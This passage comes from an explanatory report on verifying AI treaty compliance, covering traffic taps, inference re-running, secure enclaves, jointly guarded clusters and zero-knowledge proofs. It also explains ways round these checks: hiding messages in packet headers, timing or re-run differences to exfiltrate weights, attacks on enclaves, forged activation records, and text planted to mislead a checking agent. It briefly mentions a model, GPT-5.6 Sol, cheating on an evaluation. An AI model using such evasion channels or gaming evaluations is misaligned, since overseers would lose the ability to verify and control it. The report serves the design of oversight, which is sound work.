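5. The developer loads the matching prompts and answers into a sealed environment, along with the approved weights. The machines there recalculate the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the files.
6. The machines run the approved model on the recorded prompts and check whether it gives the recorded answers.

The developer can't predict which answers the verifier will pick, so it risks being caught whenever it uses another model. As with replayed training, the number of samples the verifier needs hardly depends on the total traffic.

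The recording device in Cankaya's MIRI working paper is a network tap, a fixed circuit with no software for an attacker to change. It hashes the traffic in slices, without any information about where one answer ends and the next begins. The developer therefore supplies a manifest listing what each slice contains, such as a file download or the answer to a certain request. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the sealed machines check the entries the verifier challenges.

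The hashes leave through an optical fiber that splits in two, so the developer receives the same signal as the verifier. The developer can recalculate every hash and would notice if the tap sent anything else.

Cankaya would tap the traffic entering and leaving each unit of a few hundred chips. Chips that run a model together exchange enormous arrays of numbers within the unit, but the tapped traffic is mostly prompts, answers and files, which are easier to record and interpret.

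A failed audit does not always prove cheating. A developer that can't produce the traffic behind a hash fails outright, but if the re-run gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a hardware error, such as a bit flipped by a stray particle. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate, because cheats have less to fear if they can plausibly blame a malfunction, and treating every bug as a violation will soon wreck the treaty.

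### A gateway for a whole data center

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies the idea to an entire data center. Its proposed gateway would sit on every link to the outside world, just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic.

Before hashing the traffic, the gateway limits the prover's ability to hide messages in it. Each packet of data has a header with technical fields that could carry hidden messages, so the gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers. If one side chose the numbers alone, it could hide messages in them too, so each side commits to a number, both reveal theirs, and the gateway combines them. The gateway also releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

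A hash hides its contents only if there are too many possible contents to guess. A typical model has about 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so if each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that even a specialized chip working for a month could not guess meaningful sequences longer than about seven tokens. They suggest wrapping at least ten tokens together, or hashing many packets at once.

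Their cost estimate assumes 100,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of formatting around every token, which comes to 40 gigabytes a second. In a year, the developer would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic and the verifier about 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since the tokens alone, at 3 bytes each, would take up only about 19 petabytes a year.

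Nobody has built the gateway. The only speed the paper reports for its own work is from a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. The data center in the estimate would need about 8,000 times that. Much faster versions of the components exist in equipment that monitors stock exchanges and protects military networks. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

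The design also has a gap when re-running an answer doesn't reproduce it exactly. The verifier then has to tolerate small differences, and a prover can hide information in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that shrinks this hidden channel more than 200-fold, to about 0.1 bits per token as estimated by Cankaya and colleagues. But 200,000 chips each writing 2,000 tokens a second would still provide 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte of weights in under three days. This assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the prover controls every answer. Even so, it is by far the largest remaining leak in the design, so it matters a great deal whether re-runs can be exact.

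### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model's answers vary between runs partly by design, because a program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the developer records the random seed, a re-run can repeat the same choices.

The other reason is rounding, as in replayed training. When a model answers customers, the order in which a chip adds numbers depends largely on how many requests it processes together (the batch size). The type of chip and the software version also matter. A single changed token can change the rest of the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times with the random choice switched off and got 80 different answers.

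Karvonen and colleagues avoid that problem by checking the recorded answer instead of generating it again. At each position, the verifier's machine works out which token the approved model would have produced with the same seed. Over 98% of tokens match exactly. Where they don't, the method measures how far the recorded token was from being selected, and averages this over many tokens. Reading a finished text is also three to five times faster than generating it.

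Tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, with a 1% false alarm rate, quickly detected large changes. The smallest changes, such as a slight increase in randomness, were hard to detect in the 30-billion-weight model when the honest answers came from a mixture of chips. When both sides used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even those changes.

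A second version of the method compares activations instead of words and needs far fewer tokens. It shows that the approved model would produce these activations when reading the text, but not that the approved model wrote the text.

Other researchers try to remove the difference. *Verde* (2025) relies on a software library that makes different chips add in the same order, so that a referee can settle a dispute between parties who ran the same work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that ordinary software is already repeatable if the developer records the right facts. In his tests, the same input gave identical numbers, down to the last bit, as long as five things stayed the same:

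- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the form the developer deploys;
- the way the developer divides the model among chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions were some quantized models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of model, which turns text into numbers for searching. Repeated runs matched, but results changed with the batch size and the hardware.

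Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It reproduced the intermediate values that four types of chip calculated when running a small model, Qwen3 4B. In one test it matched all 71 million values. A verifier could therefore check the calculations without owning the same chips.

| Method | How it handles differences | What it can detect | Cost to the developer |
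|---|---|---|---|
| Words, same seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | Tolerates small ones | Weights cut to 4 bits, within 300 tokens | None beyond sharing the seed |
| Compressed activations (Karvonen and colleagues) | Tolerates small ones | Weights cut to 4 bits, within 2 tokens | From under 1 byte to about 30 bytes per token |
| *TOPLOC* (2025), largest activations | Tolerates small ones | By its own account, any change of model, prompt or precision; by Karvonen and colleagues' account, not slight ones such as quantization | About 8 bytes per token |
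| *Verde* | Fixes the order of addition | Any difference, if at least one party is honest | Must use the *Verde* library |
| Exact re-running (Cankaya) | Records what causes them | Any change that affects the arithmetic | One number per step |

For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could re-run 3,200 conversations a day. Imitating the chips would require at least ten times as many processors, but thirty processors is a trivial expense. Re-running 3,200 conversations gives a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreports 0.1% of its answers.

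His program covers only inference on Nvidia chips, and it doesn't yet cover "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it runs V4, a mixture-of-experts model, in a fully repeatable way with little overhead. An earlier attempt to make results independent of batch size slowed the chips by about 20%. If DeepSeek's claim holds up, developers could agree to use such software, which would make exact checks much easier.

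### The state of the pilots

In its H200 pilot, Amodo is using Karvonen and colleagues' method to check the work that the network taps record. In a 2026 statement, it described the pilot as still under construction and gave no results. The firm has separate projects on packet hashing, tap design, power analysis and memory wiping.

A successful pilot would show that recording and re-running work together on real equipment. It would provide less evidence about mixed hardware, since identical chips are the easiest case for this method, and none about a prover who attacks the tap, unless the pilot includes such an attack.

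Lucid Computing already runs its testbed on H100 servers, and other researchers have been planning demonstrations. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people mostly agreed on what a first working system should contain. They expect small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts to be close to what a treaty would need. Cankaya also warns against being reassured by existing tools that check services for open models, because those tools work only when people can run the model themselves and compare.

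### A small change to an approved model

Fine-tuning is harder for the scheme to detect than a swap to a different model. Che and colleagues found that very little further training can restore dangerous knowledge. A model changed that slightly might answer most prompts in exactly the same words as the approved model.

The altered file has a different hash, so it would not match a whitelist, the list of models that the treaty allows. It is unclear whether re-running would show that the chips used the altered file. Karvonen and colleagues did not test a fine-tune. The closest change they tested was a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens. Their standard score detected the bug in the smaller Llama model but missed a mild form of it in the 30-billion-weight model on mixed chips. A different way of combining the scores did better.

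Exact re-running should be a better tool here. Altered weights change the intermediate numbers in almost every calculation, even when the output text is the same. Cankaya suggests that the developer record a hash of the activations near the end of the computation, which the verifier's machines can recalculate. A cheating developer could still forge that record, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that forging activation records in general would require doing the approved model's computing as well. That extra computing would deter a company that wants to save money more than it would deter a state.

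If the verifier can compare only the text of answers, it has to sample one on which the two models differ to detect a change. There may be few such answers, particularly if the change affects only certain users. Sampling for longer makes detection more likely. At a site with 100,000 chips, a verifier that re-ran 3,200 answers a day for a month would have a 95% chance of catching misuse of about 0.003% of the site's work, or three chips' worth, provided the misuse went on all month and falsified the same share of records.

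The whitelist also needs a rule for when a changed model must be tested again. The strictest rule treats every new file as a new model, including a quantized copy of an approved one. This is easy to check, because the hash is either on the list or not. But developers update their models often, and those that sell fine-tuning may have thousands of customers' versions, each needing its own test. A looser rule would let small changes through untested, and Che and colleagues' results suggest that nobody knows how small a change must be to be safe.

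### The same weights with different tools

A developer can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. Engineers wrap a model in software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools such as web search, lets it run code, and feeds the results back to it. The hash of the weights stays the same and every re-run matches, but the system may do things that the tested one couldn't.

Cankaya's example rules therefore cover AI systems, not just models. Developers would hand over hashes of their scaffolds along with their checkpoints, and an approval would apply to the combination. This seems workable for a developer's own scaffold, because the sealed machines could check whether the approved software would send the recorded prompts.

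Customers also write scaffolds, which no developer can commit to in advance. For those scaffolds, the verifier could only examine the recorded prompts and answers for signs of a forbidden use, which takes judgment, unlike checking a hash against a list. Repeating the capability tests from time to time with the best tools then available would also be sensible.

### Models for internal use only

Inspectors can't test a model through a public interface if it doesn't have one. Amodo's example claims and Cankaya's rules both cover such models.

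The location of the taps matters more in this case. If employees work from an office, their prompts and the answers cross the data center's boundary, and a gateway there records them. AI agents that work inside the data center might exchange millions of messages but send out only one short report. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway does not directly prevent hidden work and only makes it hard to get the results out. Taps around each unit of a few hundred chips would record the messages that pass between units, and the verifier could check whether the re-run work accounts for the time the chips were busy.

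A verifier could also check what is in a server's memory by using a device that requests randomly chosen pieces of the approved weights and times the reply. Reading from memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while reading from a very fast disk takes several, so a fast reply shows that the weights are loaded. The device can also fill the remaining memory with random data to show that there is no room for a second model. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network. Even a perfect result would show only that the approved weights were loaded, not that they were in use.

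### Who has to run the weights

All these checks compare the model in use with a reference calculated from the approved weights. The verifier can calculate the reference for an open model on its own computers. For a closed model, the calculation has to run on a machine that the developer accepts and the verifier trusts, such as a sealed cluster at the developer's site or a secure enclave. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records hashes of the activations between blocks of a model's layers, and an enclave recalculates a block that the customer selects.

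Cryptography offers a possible exception. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the model on its own machine and proves that a committed set of weights produced a given answer. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting any machine that holds them. The obstacle is the computing time needed to produce proofs. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 30 such chips could complete 3,200 checks in about a day, which would be practical for a treaty.

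But frontier models are much larger, and these proofs work with whole numbers, so they don't reproduce the original chips' rounding. Cankaya treats the proofs as a fallback to adopt if they mature. Until then, a verifier can confirm which closed model is in use without seeing its weights only if the model runs on a machine the verifier trusts.

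## Whether rival states can trust the same sealed room

Replaying a training run, testing a model for dangerous abilities, and checking which model customers get can all depend on a sealed machine that uses the weights and releases only a short result. Baker and colleagues, Amodo, and Cankaya all assume that rival states could trust such a machine.

The prover would distrust the sealed room for fear that its weights could be stolen, and the verifier for fear that the result could be faked. A prover that controls the machine could make it report "pass" for any model. Measures that reassure one side tend to alarm the other. For example, the weights are safest in a room that the prover builds and guards alone, but then the verifier has little reason to believe the results. The verifier may also want to keep its test questions secret, and the prover may worry about a false "fail".

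### How much a verdict gives away

Suppose the room releases only verdicts. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If the room releases 300 pass-or-fail verdicts a day, at most 300 bits a day come out, so it would take about 146 million years to release as many bits as the weights contain. Even a rougher copy, with each weight rounded to 4 bits, would take about 36 million years.

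In ordinary use, the verdicts would carry even less information, because they would be mostly predictable. If each check has a 99% chance of passing, the average information per verdict is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits, so 300 verdicts a day would carry about 24 bits.

But some valuable secrets are very small. A model's layer count fits into 7 bits if it is under 128. Whether a developer uses a certain training method is one bit, and a rival that learned it could stop spending money on alternatives. Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter, because the room handles customers' data and training data as well as weights.

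A strict limit on output protects the weights, but it can still let out small secrets about them, such as the number of layers. To protect those, both sides have to approve every program before it runs, so that the verifier can't use a verdict to learn them. They also have to be sure that no machine in the room can slip a different message into the verdict. The proposed designs differ most in how they provide this assurance.

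### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives from them a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

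1. One party, the host, starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so that the host can't read it.
2. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the test program, the layer below it records its hash.
3. Each party sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report with the hashes, that number, and a new public key that belongs to this enclave. The random number shows that the report is fresh. This step is called attestation.
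4. Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It can work these out by building the software from its published source code, or ask someone it trusts to do so.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
6. The enclave runs the program that both approved, releases the result and shuts down.

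Each party may also have code that it doesn't want to show. Trask and colleagues let it black out parts of that code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

In 2024, the UK institute, Anthropic and OpenMined piloted the procedure without putting any secrets at risk. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Each side first supplied a mock version of its material, in the same format but with invented content, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real material. The program then ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving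 files and computing took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run and approving it.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on questions about subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The questions came from a reserve that the consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor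 the answers.

This is an advance on 2024, but it depended on trust that a rival state wouldn't extend. Google's model used some proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. Google owned the model and hosted the enclave, and its own services signed and checked the attestation report, which helped confirm what the enclave was running. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

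Even a flawless enclave's guarantee depends on the host and the chip's manufacturer not colluding. It is reasonable to assume they won't when the parties are Google and an auditor. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so if the United States hosted a test of an American model, China would have to believe that Washington couldn't persuade two American companies to cooperate. Cankaya's worst case treats a government and all its companies as one adversary, so in that case the guarantee no longer holds.

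Some attacks published since 2025 make this worse because they don't need the manufacturer's help. One, TEE.fail, lets someone with physical access to a server defeat the enclave protections of all three chipmakers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that it doesn't promise protection against this type of physical attack, and SecurityWeek reports that AMD takes the same view. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

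Under a treaty, whoever hosts the enclave has physical access to it for as long as it likes. The verifier risks receiving forged reports if the prover is the host, while the prover could lose its weights if the verifier is. Chipmakers may fix this flaw, but a state can practice attacks on its own copies of the hardware and need not publish what it finds.

Enclaves are still the most mature of these designs. People can rent them today, and they slow the chips by less than 5%. They haven't been shown to work for the largest models. The Gemini test used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion weights at 16 bits would fill at least 25 such chips. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many linked enclaves as their next step. Enclaves look good enough for cooperating companies to use. Hostile states could use them as an extra layer of protection inside a room that both sides guard,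 but they would still need the guards.

### Machines that both sides guard

Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters" that each side would secure by posting guards or installing cameras, controlling who enters and what they touch, and watching for radio or other signals from the equipment. Cankaya suggests that a prover could also insist on inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and would monitor one another.

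A cluster that checks only samples is much easier to secure than a whole data center. It also doesn't need the fastest hardware, so its builders can choose parts for security and buy them from suppliers that the verifier accepts.

Guards can't tell whether a chip was tampered with before it left the factory, though. This matters because the most accurate way to repeat the prover's work is to use the same type of chip, and the verifier may not trust the prover's supplier. Baker and colleagues offer partial solutions. The prover could convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, or the verifier could check whether the suspect chips use the time and power expected from their design. The verifier could also simulate the chips in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, so it would suit only tiny samples.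 Inspecting the chips directly may not help, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can alter a chip in a way that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

The two sides would also have to agree on where to put the clusters. Putting one at every large data center would keep secrets on the owner's site, but each extra cluster is another place where something could leak. Sharing a few clusters would leave less to guard, but encrypted weights would have to be sent to them.

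Guards, cameras and ordinary servers already exist, but no two rivals have yet designed and secured a cluster together. Baker and colleagues list building one among the open problems, and Scher and Thiergart rate it as one of the projects that would have to start early.

### A guard processor for each chip

Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would attach a secure processor to each AI chip instead of putting the trusted machine in a separate room. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips that chip may exchange data with. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround the chip and processor, and could destroy the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure.

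If every chip had its own monitor, a verifier would learn much more than it could from samples. The monitors could also enforce rules. Baker and colleagues think that such power needs safeguards, such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues see more obstacles. The versions that intercept all traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chip. Covering every data center chip could mean making, installing and protecting millions of devices. FlexHEG is therefore more a research program than a product. It also depends on both sides trusting the guard processor.

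### What warhead inspectors learned

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for both the idea and the difficulty. If states agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector has to confirm that each warhead is real. Radiation detectors could help her do that, but their readings could also reveal how the warhead works.

Engineers responded with the information barrier, a device that measures the secret object and shows the inspector only a conclusion. One system, CIVET, analyzed the detector data on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, using jointly developed software, and showed the inspector only "go" or "no go". Another, TRIS, used custom hardware to do one specific comparison on a compressed radiation reading. The sealed room for AI weights likewise examines the secret weights and shows the inspector only a conclusion.

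The parties also had to trust the electronics behind the "go" light. Cankaya reports that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. A review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

Designs that need one chip both sides trust, including enclaves and FlexHEG, face a harder problem than warhead inspection does, because a machine that runs an AI model is far more complicated than one that compares two radiation readings. But verifying AI has one advantage over verifying warheads. A radiation reading varies slightly each time, whereas two computers that run the same file can get exactly the same answer if they control the rounding. Each side can then do the calculation on its own equipment and compare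 results.

### Each side brings its own computer

Cankaya builds on this possibility. He advises researchers to put much less effort into chips that two rival states can both trust. In his design, each party has to trust only its own computer, and the parts that both must trust contain no electronics that could hide anything. He recommends at least three computers, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party, with hardware and software from different suppliers. A check would run as follows:

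1. Each party installs its small cluster in the prover's data center, with no connection to the outside world except the controlled links described below.
2. The verifier's request comes in over a link that carries signals in one direction only.
3. The prover supplies the weights and other files. Optical splitters send an identical copy to every cluster.
4. Each cluster checks the hashes, repeats the calculation and applies the agreed tests.
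5. The clusters compare results. If they differ, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.
6. If they match, the result goes through a relay that belongs to the prover. The relay receives the signal and sends it out again with different timing, which erases any message hidden in the light or in the moment of sending.
7. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's cluster, which checks that the relay didn't change the result. Both parties then receive it.

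The simplest optical splitter is made of glass fibers fused together, so that light entering through one leaves through several. It has no software or circuits. Either side can examine it under a microscope, or replace it with a spare without warning and take the original to a laboratory.

This addresses both main fears. The prover can't fake a "pass", because the verifier's own computer has to reach the same result. If the verifier's computer added a secret to the output, it would no longer match the output from the prover's computer. If the two sides control rounding well enough, even a one-bit difference stops the release.

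Running a large model takes fast, complicated chips, which no party can fully vouch for. Cankaya therefore splits each party's cluster in two. A small, simple computer controls the check and sends the inputs to an untrusted fast machine. The small computer withholds the answer that the prover claimed, so a compromised fast machine can't just repeat it and has to do the calculation.

The weakest point is that the verifier's equipment handles the weights, even if it can't send them anywhere. The room has to block radio, sound and signals in the power lines almost completely. Cankaya thinks this is practical because the whole environment might fit into three server racks.

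The rule that all results must match also creates a small leak, because a dishonest cluster can send a signal by producing a wrong result on purpose. Cankaya counts this as one bit per failure and wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of failures. The leak could be larger if the verifier can see which check failed, because a cluster that chooses which of 300 checks to spoil can send one of 300 messages, or about 8 bits. Releasing one combined result a day would bring the leak back to about one bit a day.

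The prover could also abuse the rule by making its own cluster disagree when it expects a "fail", which would block the verdict. The verifier would then know that something went wrong but would not yet have proof of a violation. With three clusters, the verifier can at least see which one disagrees with the other two. The treaty would need to treat repeated disagreements by one party's cluster as grounds for a closer inspection, much as it would treat a refusal to hand over files.

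So far this is a design on paper. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use its principle of comparing the outputs of several computers, although usually to guard against breakdowns instead of attackers. Researchers have built a prototype in which a small checking circuit, described in about 3,500 lines of code, controls what an untrusted processor may send out. Most of the parts are on sale, but the simple computers in charge of each check may need custom chips. Nobody yet knows whether the assembled system would withstand an attack by a state.

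### Proofs instead of a room

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the sealed room. A developer could use them to show that committed weights produced a given answer, without any of the verifier's equipment handling the weights.

Random tests can check a calculation with far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If the developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, the verifier can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*. For tables of 10,000 by 10,000, this takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications instead of 10^12. If the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number *p*, as a clock does at 12, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most 1 in *p*.

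In that example, the verifier sees the tables. A zero-knowledge system runs more elaborate tests of this kind on numbers that the developer has committed to but keeps hidden, so the verifier learns only that the tests passed.

The developer has to do the extra computing. For a 13-billion-weight model, the zkLLM system takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token to produce a proof. Ordinary inference takes about two operations per weight and token, which an A100 running at 40% of its top speed does in about 0.016 picoseconds. The proof therefore takes roughly 1,900 times as long as running the model.

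Proving speed is improving quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight and token for a 32-billion-weight model, although its proofs don't hide the weights. It also cites FlashProve, a system that does hide them. On an H100, FlashProve has proved a much larger mixture-of-experts model at 0.56 picoseconds per active weight and token, which by the same estimate takes about 110 times as long as ordinary inference. Speed also depends heavily on the chip. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), an ordinary processor needed almost nine minutes to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion weights.

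Even a hundredfold overhead may be acceptable if inspectors check only samples. At FlashProve's rate, one H100 could prove 300 answers of 1,024 tokens each in under five hours for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. That estimate is optimistic, because proofs of one mixture-of-experts model with the method in *Sable* took 6 to 11 times as much compute per active weight as FlashProve's, partly because they must cover all the weights, not just those a token uses. But even with 11 times the compute, three chips could finish the 300 proofs in a day.

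Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles models with up to 13 billion weights. At that size, proving the parts of the calculation that the system covers took 131 seconds for a sample of 512 tokens, and committing to the weights took about another half hour. A frontier training run processes trillions of tokens, so a developer could prove only a tiny part of it this way.

Some fast proofs reveal weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that produces a proof in milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on the same 7-billion-weight model. But each proof contains a sample of the weights. The sample and the data needed to check it take up about 1.7 megabytes. At 300 proofs a day, a verifier might collect up to half a gigabyte of weights daily, or two terabytes in about 11 years.

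Zero-knowledge proofs also have gaps. Cankaya notes that the standard systems hide the weights but make the model's architecture public, and Anthropic won't show its architecture even to METR. The developer also has to see the test questions, since it runs the model itself, whereas an enclave can keep them secret. This matters a great deal for a secret test of dangerous abilities, but little for checking which model answered the customers, because the developer already has their prompts.

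Cryptographic proofs are the only one of these designs that doesn't require either side to trust a machine the other has touched. They already work for medium-sized models, but a treaty would need them to work for frontier models while also hiding the architecture and reproducing the rounding of real chips.

### Human testers in the room

In all of these designs, a program does the testing. People are better at noticing something odd and changing their approach, which is why evaluators ask for hands-on access. But human testers will remember what they saw, whereas operators can wipe a computer's memory after a test.

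A tester couldn't carry the weights out in her memory. If she read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day and remembered all of it, at about 10 bits a word, she would leave with 1.2 million bits a day and would need more than 36,000 years to match the size of the weight file. But she could easily remember one good idea about how the model works. People in the room are therefore a threat to small secrets, which a limit on output doesn't protect.

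The alternative is to keep testers outside and let more information out of the room. The table shows how much would get out, again assuming 300 tests a day and a model with a trillion weights. The last row assumes a hypothetical model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 16-bit numbers per token.

| What the room releases per test | Bits per test | Time to release as many bits as the weights contain |
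|---|---|---|
| "Pass" or "fail" | 1 | 146 million years |
| A score from 0 to 100 | 7 | 21 million years |
| A 1,000-word answer | 48,000 | 3,000 years |
| All activations for a 1,000-token prompt | 1.6 × 10^10 | 3 days |

Releasing text would still not put the weights at risk, though a rival would get the model's advice, as it would through an API. AVERI's test of Gemini released text, since AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves. Releasing all the activations could expose the weights, because the weights turn each layer's activations into the next layer's, so someone with enough activations could in principle work the weights out. Trask and colleagues list reading and steering activations among the tests for which evaluators now ask for the weights. Under a treaty, such tests would have to run entirely inside the room.

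Testers can keep some of their flexibility without much extra output if they choose each test after seeing the last result. The room could report each result as a pass, a wrong answer, a refusal or a technical error. That is 2 bits per test, and the tester would know whether to look for a better prompt or a different task. Testing this way takes longer because both sides have to approve every new program. If each approval took 28 minutes, as the whole process did in the 2024 pilot, 20 rounds would take more than nine hours of joint work.

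An AI agent could do the exploring inside the room instead. Cankaya cites a protocol in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so its answer also carries at most 2 bits. Its operators can delete the agent afterwards. But the prover could plant text in the files to mislead the agent, and the verifier couldn't read the files to check. Both sides would also have to accept the agent's judgment, which is hard when the result depends on interpretation, as METR's did when it had to decide how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.
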